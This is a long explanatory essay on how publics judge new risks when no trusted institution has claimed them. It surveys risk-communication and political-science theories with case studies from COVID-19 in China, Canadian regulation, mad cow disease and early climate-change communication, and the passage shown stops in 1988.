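# How publics form beliefs about a new risk before any trusted institution has claimed it

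## What it means for a risk to have no trusted claimant

When a hazard is new, most people have no way to measure it. They form a view by deciding whose account to believe, and usually an institution such as a health ministry or food regulator has the job of giving one. But sometimes no institution has given an account yet, or people don't trust the ones that have. Political scientists, sociologists and researchers in risk communication (the exchange of information about hazards between experts, officials and everyone else) have studied what people do then. The question came up over climate change, genetically modified food and COVID-19, and has come up again over artificial intelligence.

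In the first weeks of COVID-19 in China, people who wanted to know how dangerous the new illness was could wait for official notices or read what others were posting. *Communication Mechanisms and Implications of the COVID-19 Risk Event*, a study of Chinese online communities, describes the official reports as late and unclear, and the self-published ones as quicker, more open and more complete. Rumours also spread fast. Readers therefore got little information from the sources with official standing, and had no good way to tell which of the many others were right.

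### Claiming a risk

To claim a risk is to take public responsibility for saying how serious it is and what people should do about it. An institution can accept one of these responsibilities without the other. In the autumn of 2020, the premier of Manitoba, Canada, told residents that "a government can't protect you from this virus" and that they had to protect each other. The premier accepted that the virus was dangerous but left much of the response to citizens. A few weeks later, the government resumed some of that responsibility by hiring a private security firm to enforce its public health orders (National Observer, 2020).

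People who lack a trusted claimant still rely on some person or body as their default authority. Who that is depends partly on why they have no trusted claimant.

In the simplest case, nobody speaks about the risk, either because nobody knows of the hazard yet or because the harm is familiar and nobody treats it as a problem that needs a spokesman.

In other cases, an institution has the knowledge and people would probably believe it, but it stays silent. China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came close to this during COVID-19. The country's law on communicable diseases sets out the CDC's duties in detail but, as *Addressing unforeseen public health risks* points out, leaves open whether the CDC may release information about epidemics. The health authorities gave press conferences and issued notices, but people mostly went to internet platforms like Ding Xiang Doctor and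 Baidu with their questions, such as what the risk was in their own district or what to do about their own health.

An institution can also speak at length about a risk and not be believed. Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, had claimed its risk about as fully as an institution can. Yet its freedom to decide with little or no public input fed much of the controversy over nuclear power, according to Ali's (2003) review of *In the Chamber of Risks*, a book by the Canadian risk scholar William Leiss.

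Several bodies may claim the same risk at once and contradict each other. This happened in Canada with MMT, a manganese-based petrol additive. Five risk assessments since the 1970s had found no significant danger to health or the environment from the manganese. Car makers said the additive fouled their pollution controls. Federal politicians banned it under pressure from the car makers, and then had to pay its manufacturer 20 million dollars, according to Environment Canada's *The Trouble With Science* (2000), a summary of a talk by Leiss.

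These four situations call for different remedies. A silent agency can help by speaking, but a distrusted agency that says more may only give people more to disbelieve. Where five bodies already contradict each other, a sixth announcement does little to resolve the disagreement. The situations can also overlap, since some people in a country may have heard nothing from an agency while others have heard it and think it is lying.

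### The risk information vacuum

Leiss and Douglas Powell, a food safety researcher at the University of Guelph, gave the problem its best-known name, the "risk information vacuum," in *Mad Cows and Mother's Milk* (1997). The vacuum forms when those who know about a hazard do not explain it to the public, and other accounts fill it. Ali defines the idea more loosely, as the gap between the experts' unfolding technical description of a risk and the public's understanding of it. That gap could remain wide even if an agency explained the risk regularly.

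*Mad Cows and Mother's Milk, Second Edition* (Powell and Leiss, 2004) groups most of its cases under two headings that suggest who left the vacuum. Dioxins and silicone breast implants come under "Waiting for the Science", while plant biotechnology and a milk-boosting hormone for cows come under "Waiting for the Regulators".

Scientists have a decent reason to wait, because they want to check their results, but waiting and speaking early can both do harm. In the Chinese case, scientists published late because they kept verifying, and when new findings then contradicted old ones, the public trusted the government and official media less. Canadian regulators had a similar problem when they revised their rules on pulp mill waste water as the science changed. People thought the revisions were arbitrary or the result of industry lobbying.

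The regulators' silence is harder to excuse. Leiss distinguishes *risk management*, assessing and controlling a hazard, from *risk issue management*, dealing with the public controversy around it. He argues that governments have become fairly good at the first but neglect the second, mainly because risk assessors often refuse to accept that the controversy is legitimate. Ali guesses that their training taught them to keep technical work free of outside interference.

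*Dealing with external stakeholders during the crisis* warns that less credible and less accurate material will fill the space, and quotes a practitioner's maxim, "In the absence of information, misinformation becomes news". Like other research on organisations in crisis, it takes the organisation's perspective, and its warning does not always hold. The self-published accounts in China were, on the whole, more complete than the official ones. In Vancouver, residents who opposed a large mobile phone antenna used the internet to learn the technical arguments, found allies abroad and became skilled at questioning experts. Leiss and his co-author G. Paoli noticed that scientific evidence and anecdote blended in such disputes until they were hard to tell apart, which is a different problem from plain falsehood.

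Once others have filled the space, the institution has a hard time getting it back. Leiss's extended example is dioxins, a family of toxic industrial pollutants. He judged that controls begun in 1965 had removed any significant risk by 1985, though Greenpeace presumably disagreed. Fifteen years later, chemical and plastics firms were still spending heavily to push emissions below the level that instruments can detect, and Greenpeace alone had kept the issue going for more than half of its thirty years. Consulting the public late makes things worse. With both MMT and genetically modified crops, the Canadian government consulted the public only after committing itself to a policy, and people felt, in Ali's word, "hoodwinked". By then an agency is one more party to the dispute. It can polish its messages, but Leiss observed that "very few people listen to these clever messages" or change their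 minds because of them.

Leiss recommended that governments let credible third parties, such as national academies, explain risks to the public. He was president of one such academy, the Royal Society of Canada, at the time. The advice may still be sound, but whether a third party seems independent depends on the audience. One of his model projects was a website on chemicals that disturb hormones. A group of university centres managed it, but the American and Canadian chemical industry paid for it, so a wary reader might not consider it a third party.

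The evidence for the vacuum consists of case histories, which Powell and Leiss chose because communication had gone wrong. Harris (1997), reviewing *Mad Cows and Mother's Milk*, describes the book as a compendium of ways to fail. Without comparable cases in which officials kept quiet and little followed, nobody can say how often silence produces a controversy. By 2000, Leiss sounded less hopeful. He called long controversies normal and said that no improvement in assessment or communication would make them go away. If he was right, filling the vacuum achieves less than the metaphor implies.

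### Whether there is ever a true vacuum

A deeper problem with the metaphor is that people facing a new hazard usually have plenty of sources, including newspapers, relatives, campaigners and their own experience. An official who sees an absence of information may simply dislike the sources people are using. *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, supports this. It analysed British press and television reporting of risk in the first half of 1999 and examined how lay people responded. It rejected the idea that the public passively receives expert knowledge, and found that people combined their own experience, what they knew from their surroundings and what the media told them.

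The sociologist Brian Wynne argues in *Patronising Joe Public* (1996) that officials see a worried public and diagnose ignorance, when the worry comes from distrust. Hardly anyone can observe a modern risk directly, but people can judge whether the institutions in charge of it behave reliably. Wynne thinks this is the right thing to judge, because someone who depends on an unreliable institution is in more danger. "The real risks lie in social dependency", he writes. On this view, more information from the same institution cannot help much, but it would help if the institution admitted what it does not know and cannot control.

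Wynne's article is a polemic and asserts more than it documents. But he was writing about mad cow disease, and the record shows that officials said a lot about it. In *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone blame official reassurances for undermining precaution. HSJ's *The Mad Cow Crisis*, a book review, blames the government for withholding scientific reports and so leaving the press to fill the void. Both can be true, because an institution can say a lot and still withhold what people need to know.

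The word "vacuum" reasonably describes a situation in which an institution knows about a hazard and says nothing, though people would believe it if it spoke. The word is misleading when officials use it to describe a public that has heard them but doesn't believe them.

### Opinion leaders, credible sources and owners

Three concepts help describe whoever the public ends up listening to. An *opinion leader* is someone whose views on a subject influence the people around them or a wider audience, whether or not they hold any office. The classic theory of opinion leaders is the "two-step flow", in which news reaches many people through them. *Source credibility* is how far an audience thinks a source knows the truth (expertise) and will tell it (trustworthiness). *Party issue ownership* is a party's reputation among voters for handling an issue better than its rivals.

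It is easy to run these together, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Suppose that a phone company plans a mast next to a school. The shopkeeper opposite is against it, and within a week so are most of his customers, although they would cheerfully admit that he knows nothing about radio waves and enjoys a fuss. He is an opinion leader with little credibility. A physicist lives two streets away. Everyone would believe her, but nobody has asked and she has not brought it up, so she has credibility and no influence. Then there is a local councillor whose party has the best name in town on the environment. Voters would happily give his party the file. They do not believe a word he says about the mast in an election year, and nobody changes their mind on his account. What he has is ownership, and even that belongs to his party and is only on loan to him. (The phone company's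 engineer has half of credibility: people grant that she knows, and doubt that she would tell.)

Scholars use "ownership" in at least three senses. The one that applies to parties comes from election research. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, Petrocik (1996) theorized that campaigns work by setting the criteria voters use to choose, so candidates stress the issues on which they have the advantage. For him, a party owns an issue when it has a reputation for being able to solve the problem, which it earns through a "history of attention, initiative, and innovation". A new risk has no such history, so under this theory a party could own it at the start only if voters filed it under an older issue that the party already owned.

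People may also associate a party with an issue without thinking it the best party to deal with it. In *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) asked an online panel of 6,624 Flemish voters in Belgium which party they spontaneously thought of in connection with an issue, even if they did not favour its position. They also asked how suitable each party was to deal with the issue, on a scale from 0 to 10. On the environment, 95 per cent thought of the Greens, but only 59 per cent gave them the highest suitability score, including ties, compared with 35 per cent for the Liberals and 28 per cent for the Christian Democrats. Across all issues and parties, the two measures hardly correlated.

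The panel did not represent the whole electorate, though a smaller representative survey found much the same associations between parties and issues. Ratings of a party's competence on an issue correlated with how much the respondent liked the party's ideas in general (0.68), but whether the respondent associated the party with the issue barely did. A voter who tells a pollster that a party is "best on" some risk may therefore largely be reporting that she likes the party. Competence ratings had a direct effect on the vote, while association had an effect only among voters who thought the issue important, and it changed their probability of voting for a party by no more than a few percentage points.

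The sociologist Joseph Gusfield used "ownership" in a different sense. In *The Culture of Public Problems*, his 1981 study of drinking and driving, owning a public problem means having the recognised power to define it and to say who must act on it. Party ownership is about who would handle an already defined issue best, whereas Gusfield's kind includes the power to define the issue. Deaths on the road after drinking might count as the fault of reckless drivers, of unsafe cars, or of towns that give people no other way home from a bar, and each definition makes a different body responsible for acting. The owner need not be a party or an agency. The Communication Initiative gives the example of Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group formed at the start of the 1980s, and summarises research which holds that hardly anyone identified drink-driving as a major social problem before the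 group arrived. That is surely too strong, since Gusfield had published a book-length study of the problem by 1981. But the group did gain the power to define the problem and publicise it. Claiming a risk is an attempt at this kind of ownership, and it succeeds only if others recognise the claim.

### Why "publics"

A whole country seldom recognises a claimant all at once. A public is a group of people who share sources of information and habits of trust, and one country contains several. Belgium is a clear example because its Flemish and French-speaking regions have separate party systems. When Walgrave and colleagues asked which party people associated with immigration, half of the Flemish sample named the extreme right. In French-speaking Wallonia only 10 per cent did, and the Socialists came first with 28 per cent. On the environment, both regions named their Greens, at 87 and 85 per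 cent. A national average would have hidden the disagreement on immigration and made the agreement on the environment look unremarkable. In most countries the publics are less clearly separated, so the divisions between them are harder to see.

### What each kind of study can show

A case history follows one risk through time. It can establish who spoke first, who held back and what people did next, but it reveals little about causes, because the historian has a single outbreak or scandal to study and usually picked it knowing how it ended. Field studies trace who talks to whom in a real community, and can detect influence between neighbours that a national poll would miss. But people who talk to each other are often alike to begin with, so their agreement is weak evidence of influence.

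Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Researchers give each group a different text, or the same text from a different source, and compare the answers. Any difference larger than chance would produce then comes from what people read. The weakness is realism, because outside the experiment people choose their sources, hear the other side and forget. *The (in)stability of voters' perceptions*, a study of the 2015 Swiss election, notes that most earlier work on whether issue ownership changes had relied on experiments, and doubts how much they reveal about the dynamics of a real campaign.

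Surveys measure what people say they believe and whom they say they trust at a given date, and the Belgian results show how much the answers depend on the wording. Content analysis counts who and what appears in the news but doesn't measure whether the audience was convinced. Researchers often compare the two. Powell, in *Risk Assessment*, did so for food poisoning after contaminated hamburgers killed four American children and made more than 700 people ill in 1993. North American news coverage of microbes in food doubled between late 1993 and the middle of 1994, and in yearly surveys Americans came to rank spoilage as their top worry about food. The coverage may have alarmed people, or the deaths may have alarmed both the public and editors, and the two trends alone can't show which. The Swiss researchers had a better chance of finding out because they combined a panel survey, which returns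 to the same voters, with an automated analysis of media coverage during the campaign. Such a design can at least show whether the news changed before opinions did.

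## Theories of how people judge a risk they cannot check

Even when people start to worry about a hazard just after newspapers raise concerns about it, the cause could be the nature of the hazard, the people the papers quoted, or neighbours who had read the same papers. Researchers have proposed several theories about which of these causes the worry. They were mostly working on different questions, so the theories can often be true together, but the theories differ on who is likely to become a default authority.

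### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. The ratings fell into two groups. *Dread risk* covers hazards that are catastrophic, fatal and instinctively frightening. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, involuntary and slow to show their effects, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed seem to understand. Slovic, who developed the idea through the 1980s, held that these qualities shape how risky something seems, sometimes more than the number of deaths does. Nuclear power, for example, often feels more dangerous than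 cars, which kill and injure far more people each year.

In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. On the seven-point dread scale, nuclear power averaged 5.28 and motor vehicles 2.56. People ranked the thirty risks in nearly the same order as in 1978 (the two rankings correlated at 0.83), and dread had more influence than before. In 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted it made safer, but in 2013 that link was too weak to distinguish from chance. People rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average they judged the current risk from handguns to be about acceptable. So even a good theory of what frightens people would not explain what they want done about it, and an institution that claims a risk has to address both.

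If the theory holds for new hazards, people will fear one that is invisible, involuntary and possibly catastrophic before anyone has argued that it is dangerous. An official who responds with casualty figures does not address the qualities that frightened them.

Researchers dispute how well dread and unfamiliarity explain perceived risk. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimated that they account for only about 20 per cent of the variance in the raw data. Other studies often got stronger results by averaging everyone's ratings of each hazard before analysing them. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, point out that this averaging hides disagreement between people and makes the relationships look stronger than they are. For example, if one person dreads pesticides but not surgery, and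 another dreads surgery but not pesticides, their average ratings would show mild worry about both, which neither feels.

Sjöberg later concluded that novelty in particular has little effect on perceived risk. The list of thirty hazards is a poor test of that conclusion, because it includes items such as railways and X-rays, and the 2013 participants thought that scientists understood every item well. A bigger gap is that the theory suggests which hazards will worry people but hardly deals with which sources they will then listen to.

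### Social amplification

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions, while serious hazards such as indoor radon hardly bother anyone. They borrowed from communications theory the idea that whoever passes on a signal can strengthen or weaken it.

The process begins with an event such as an accident, a leak or a scientific discovery. Information about it travels through "amplification stations", which can be scientists, agencies, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders or friends. They filter the information, decode it, draw inferences from it (often by rules of thumb) and attach values to it. They also compare their interpretation with that of the people around them, decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and act on that decision.

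Kasperson and colleagues divide the social amplification of risk into two stages. In the first, information moves from one station to the next, and four of its qualities matter: its volume, how far people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations its words carry. Volume alone may raise concern, even when the coverage is balanced. The filtering can start with the risk assessors. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, when the public was very anxious about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol was also exposing people to the chemical. Journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about tainted food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

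The second stage is society's response. People judge what they have heard by rules of thumb and by their values, political groups take up the issue, and places or products can acquire a stigma. People also read an event as a sign of what may be coming. A train crash that kills many may cause little wider alarm because the system is familiar, whereas a small accident at a nuclear reactor may lead people to think that nobody is in control. Even reassurance can be read as a bad sign. When regulators announce that a contaminant in drinking water is a very low risk compared with others, people may conclude that the regulators do not care who gets hurt, so an institution can lose standing by claiming a risk.

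The effects then spread, or "ripple", to others. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated when Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

The framework is easier to apply to a past controversy than to a future one. It can accommodate almost any outcome because it includes so many stations and allows for both amplification and its opposite, attenuation. The 1988 paper left open whether a full theory would ever predict how the public responds to new risks. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) report the criticism that nobody can test the framework, along with the reply that it can usefully organise evidence without predicting anything. They discuss a study of opioids in the United States,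 where warning signs grew in the years before 2011 but the public response stayed muted. The researchers found the framework useful for ordering this history but not for prediction.

Another critic, Steve Rayner, objected that the idea of amplification assumes a correct expert assessment, which society then distorts. The 1988 paper denies that any such "true" risk exists. Yet its opening puzzle, that minor risks provoke major reactions, only makes sense if the experts' assessment determines which risks are minor. With a new risk, the experts may not have agreed on an assessment.

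Researchers have tested parts of the social amplification of risk framework. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, an early study of 128 hazard events, found that amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the risk. But Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) note in *Media amplification under the floodlight* that the field still lacks clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened, and that studies have typically started from a single topic or event. They instead searched 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021 for general risk vocabulary and identified 14 events that stood out from ordinary risk news. They also found that COVID-19 pushed other risks out of the news.

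That evidence is about coverage, and effects on belief are harder to establish. Wiedicke, Stehr and Rossmann (2024), in *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception*, analysed German television news during the first wave of COVID-19 and surveyed the same people twice. People who watched only private channels, whose coverage had more of the alarming features, ended up rating the disease as more severe than any other group did. Over time, though, channel choice made a significant difference only to how likely people thought they were to catch it. These findings partly support the framework, but they come from one country.

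### Availability cascades

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a more specific account of how alarm grows in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They started from the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an informational cascade, someone who knows little about a chemical hears two neighbours say that it causes cancer, and believes them. When she repeats the claim, the next person has heard it from three people, none of whom has checked it. Meanwhile, in a reputational cascade, people with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming indifferent to sick children. Each repetition also makes the danger easier to call to mind, so the belief seems more plausible as it spreads.

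Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and one of their main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. Residents there campaigned in the late 1970s and helped make toxic waste a national issue.

If Kuran and Sunstein are right, two similar towns could reach opposite beliefs about the same hazard because different people happened to speak up first. People would defer by default to whoever spread the most memorable story early, even if that person knew little about the hazard.

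A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, and the two look alike to an outside observer. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to shield regulators from surges of public alarm and give scientific assessment more weight. Their approach makes sense when a sound assessment exists, but it helps less when scientists haven't reached a conclusion or the public doesn't believe them.

The psychological part of the theory also has weaker support than its fame suggests. Sjöberg found that heuristics, chiefly availability, explain only a small part of risk perception, and that research had not clearly shown media content to influence it. The evidence is better that messages change as people pass them on. Moussaïd and colleagues sent information about a controversial subject along chains of people and saw the risk grow in the retelling, according to Jagiello and Hills (2018), who ran a similar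 experiment with high-dread and low-dread topics. The messages also became shorter and less accurate over ten people, according to Kasperson and colleagues' 2022 review. Such chains reproduce the retelling but not the fear of disapproval, which is half of Kuran and Sunstein's theory.

### Messages from elites

The political scientist John Zaller thought that people are influenced mostly by politicians, officials, journalists and experts, rather than by their neighbours as in a cascade. His *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how messages from these elites turn into the answers people give to pollsters.

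People must first *receive* a message, and those who follow politics closely receive more. They then *accept* it unless they notice that it conflicts with their values, which usually takes a cue such as which party is behind it. Over time they collect considerations, some of which contradict each other. When a pollster calls, they *sample* whatever is at the top of their minds and answer on that basis, so the same person may answer differently next month without having reconsidered anything.

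A message persuades people only if they both receive it and accept it, so it often has the most effect on those who pay moderate attention to politics. As an invented example, suppose a message goes against the values of three people. Someone who follows politics closely has a 90 per cent chance of receiving it but only a 20 per cent chance of accepting it if she does, so her chance of being persuaded is 18 per cent. Someone who never watches the news has a 10 per cent chance of receiving it and would then have a 90 per cent chance of accepting it, which makes 9 per cent. A casual newspaper reader has a 50 per cent chance at each step, which makes 25 per cent.

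Zaller's model predicts that when elites agree, attentive people of all political leanings move towards the elite view. When elites divide by party, attentive people divide too, and the inattentive barely notice. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals and conservatives tended to support the war in 1964 but had split by 1970. The model therefore implies that a new risk will become politicised first among elites and then among the best informed. It also implies that until then people will accept much of what they hear, because they have few party cues to tell them which messages to resist.

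Zaller largely took elite messages as given, which leaves unclear why the public sometimes worries first. Love Canal is hard for his model to explain because residents there were campaigning before most national politicians took an interest. He also had little need to ask whether people trust an institution itself. Wynne argues that people judge whether the institutions in charge behave reliably, but this judgment has no obvious place in Zaller's model except as one more consideration.

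### Shared values

In *Social Trust* (1995), the psychologists Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich argued that people who can't assess a hazard decide whom to trust by looking for someone who seems to want what they want. A person asks herself, perhaps without noticing, what matters most in the situation (say, children's health, or jobs) and whether the people in charge seem to care about the same thing. If they do, she can leave the details to them. This shared-values trust needs very little information, which is an advantage when the risk is new. Michael Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that people who thought they shared values with those managing a technology trusted them more, and that people with more trust saw smaller risks and larger benefits.

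People can also rely on an institution because it has performed well before, which Earle and Siegrist call *confidence* and distinguish from trust. Siegrist (2019), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, argues that researchers should ask which form of trust people use in a given situation, as well as whether trust matters. With a new risk, people would probably rely more on shared values, since no institution has yet had the chance to handle it well or badly. Different publics would then have different default authorities from the beginning, even before politicians had divided them. Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, which experimenters have tested directly, likewise holds that people find experts more credible when the experts' conclusions fit the values of their own group.

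The theory that people trust those who share their values could be circular. Someone who already fears a technology may decide that its critics share her values because they share her fear, and studies of genetically modified food have examined which comes first. Competence also seems to matter more than the theory allows. Bearth and Siegrist, whose work Kasperson and colleagues include in their 2022 review, studied whether people lost trust in nuclear operators after the Fukushima nuclear accident because the operators no longer seemed able to run a plant. They also doubt the popular idea that trust, once damaged, goes into a "death spiral".

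### The novice and the two experts

Shared values may explain whom people believe, but someone can share your values and be wrong about chemistry. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what a layperson would be justified in believing. His novice faces two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other, and she has no opinion on the subject that she would rely on. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she can still look for about the experts, and a new risk makes nearly all of them harder to use.

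A layperson choosing between two experts can listen to their arguments. Most of the premises will be "esoteric", meaning she can't tell whether they are true. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, she may reasonably take this as a sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. Such speakers have a further advantage when the risk is new, because an honest expert has to admit how little anyone knows.

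A novice judging a dispute between experts can count how many other experts agree with each side. The count can mislead if those experts are copying someone else's view, as when a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. The first specialists in a new risk may be few, and may have learned most of what they know from each other.

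People can also judge a speaker by third-party appraisals, such as degrees and professional licences. These work when a field has settled what counts as competence. A new hazard may have no such field, so the doctor, chemist and economist who comment on it may all have excellent credentials, but in other fields.

Interests and biases are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company funding. This kind of evidence is the most usable for a new risk, since outsiders can often find out who pays whom. But the people who know most about a new technology often work for the firms that make it, and their critics may need alarm to raise money, so both sides can have interests that bias them. A bias shared by a whole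 discipline, for instance because everyone in it wants funding, is much harder to see.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can check. People who are repeatedly right must know something others don't. But few predictions about a new risk can be checked yet. A novice can rely on a record from an older hazard, such as by trusting an agency about a new virus because it was right about influenza, but she has to guess whether the skill carries over. And if people heed a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm.

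Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, agrees that novices have little hope of settling the dispute by assessing the issue themselves, but argues for abandoning the problem as he posed it.

### An illustration: one warning, two publics

Simple probability shows how much a warning should change someone's mind. The numbers that follow are an illustration and don't describe any real agency.

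Two publics both think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new chemical is seriously dangerous, and both hear the same agency warn against it. One public trusts the agency, believing that it warns 80 per cent of the time when a danger is real and 10 per cent when it isn't. Of 1,000 such chemicals, 100 would be dangerous, and the agency would warn about 80 of them. It would also warn about 90 of the 900 harmless ones. So 80 of its 170 warnings would be correct, and the trusting public should put the chance of serious danger at about 47 per cent.

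The wary public agrees that the agency catches 80 per cent of real dangers, but thinks it also raises the alarm over half of the harmless chemicals. With 100 dangerous chemicals and 900 harmless ones, that makes 80 correct warnings and 450 false ones. Only 80 of the 530 warnings are correct, so after a warning this public should raise its estimate of the chance that a chemical is dangerous from 10 per cent to just 15 per cent.

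The two publics began with the same estimate and heard the same words, and neither made a mistake. They now differ by 32 percentage points only because they disagree about how often the agency raises false alarms. They could check the agency's record on an old hazard, but for a new one they have to estimate the false-alarm rate from something else, and shared values or party cues are obvious candidates. This shows that such a disagreement can be rational, but real publics may also differ because one of them is reasoning badly.

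If the agency says nothing, the trusting public should lower its estimate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, because it expects the agency to speak up about real dangers. An institution that leaves a risk information vacuum while it checks its results may therefore reassure the people who trust it most.

The effect of a second warning is easier to calculate using odds. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each warning multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real divided by the chance of hearing it if it isn't. For the trusting public this is 80/10, or 8, which gives odds of 8 to 9, the same 47 per cent as before. A second source that is equally reliable and reaches its view independently multiplies the odds by 8 again, raising the estimate to 88 per cent.

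If the second source merely copies the first, it would repeat a false warning as readily as a true one. Its ratio is 1, and the estimate stays at 47 per cent. Goldman proves the general point with this formula, where X and Y are the two sources:

combined ratio = [P(X warns | danger) ÷ P(X warns | no danger)] × [P(Y warns | X warns, danger) ÷ P(Y warns | X warns, no danger)]

The second bracket determines how much Y's agreement adds to the evidence. If Y repeats X's warnings equally often whether X is right or wrong, the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, even if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time. If Y does a little checking, its agreement adds a little evidence. For example, if Y would repeat 90 per cent of X's true warnings and 80 per cent of the false ones, the trusting public should move from 47 to 50 per cent.

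The wary public has more to gain from independent sources. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise its confidence from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent. One warning and nine copies would raise it only to 15 per cent. Yet Kasperson and colleagues observed in 1988 that people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it repeatedly, especially from different sources. If they don't realise that the sources are copying each other, they will end up far more confident than the evidence warrants. Two publics can also disagree about whether the sources are independent, as when one regards ten scientists as separate sources and the other regards them as a single clique.

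### Where the theories disagree

The table shows what these theories imply about who becomes a default authority, because most of the theorists were not trying to explain that. Goldman's row is about whom people *should* believe.

| Theory | Likely default authority for a new risk | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dread and unfamiliarity (Slovic) | Nobody in particular | The hazard's own qualities matter more than who speaks about it |
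| Social amplification (Kasperson and colleagues) | Whichever media, groups or friends pass on the most, and the most striking, information | An institution can lose the role through the way it handles an event |
| Availability cascades (Kuran and Sunstein) | Whoever first gets a memorable case into wide circulation | Timing can outweigh both expertise and values |
| Receive-accept-sample (Zaller) | Political elites and the experts they rely on; once elites divide, those on one's own side | Publics split after elites do, and the most attentive split first |
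| Shared-values trust (Earle, Cvetkovich, Siegrist) | Whoever seems to care about the same things, with or without expertise | Publics can have different authorities from the start, without party cues |
| Novice and two experts (Goldman) | Whoever has the best record on similar questions and the least reason to mislead | Popularity and shared values count only if they indicate reliability |

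## Climate change in the 1980s and after

Climate change has tested these theories for decades. At the start of the 1980s, most Americans had not heard of it, and no American institution had taken charge of explaining it. By the end of 1988, governments had set up an international body to explain it. American opinion still divided by party, but mostly from the late 1990s on, and that timing counts against some of the usual explanations.

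### Scientists volunteer

In a 1981 survey, 38 per cent of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect, according to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), part of Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics. When pollsters described the problem as carbon dioxide building up and changing the weather, nearly two-thirds of people called it somewhat or very serious. Many of them had probably never considered it before the pollster asked. In another survey, about equal numbers of Canadians attributed climate change to industrial pollution, nuclear tests and space exploration.

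Environmental groups could have claimed the risk. The Sierra Club had known about it since the early 1970s, but paid it little attention because a distant, global problem seemed unlikely to rouse people the way a local oil spill would. Most climate scientists didn't want to claim it either. One explained that scientists who enter politics lose credibility, and many assumed that official reports would be enough to make governments act.

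A few scientists, including the climate modeller Stephen Schneider and James Hansen of a NASA institute in New York, did go to the public, which disgusted some of their colleagues. Schneider admitted that he found it hard to be both effective and honest, because a twenty-second television spot left no time for caveats. So a layperson trying to judge the experts, like Goldman's novice, mostly heard from those willing to leave caveats out.

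These scientists reached the public through only a few people. American journalists tended to take their cues from the *New York Times*, whose editors relied on their science writer, Walter Sullivan, who listened to Schneider and especially Hansen. In 1981 Hansen sent Sullivan a paper a few days before *Science* published it, and the greenhouse effect made the front page of the *Times* for the first time. *Source Influence on Journalistic Decisions and News Coverage of Climate Change* (Anderson, 2017) also describes scientists as the main news sources on the subject in the early and middle 1980s, which was unusual because journalists normally favor government officials as sources.

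When official bodies did speak, they contradicted each other. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned that warming could be catastrophic and that people would feel its effects within a few years. Days later the National Academy of Sciences issued a much calmer report, which Sullivan summed up as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it". Other officials in the Reagan administration used the Academy's report to call the EPA alarmist. The quarrel got the subject onto national television. But AIP notes that by then people's views on environmental regulation often predicted whether they believed in global warming. By 1984 press coverage was falling again.

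### The summer of 1988

Scientists had also been trying to reach governments through an international committee. After a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, two United Nations bodies and the International Council of Scientific Unions formed the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a panel of seven experts. Its members spoke only for themselves, and no government was responsible for their conclusions.

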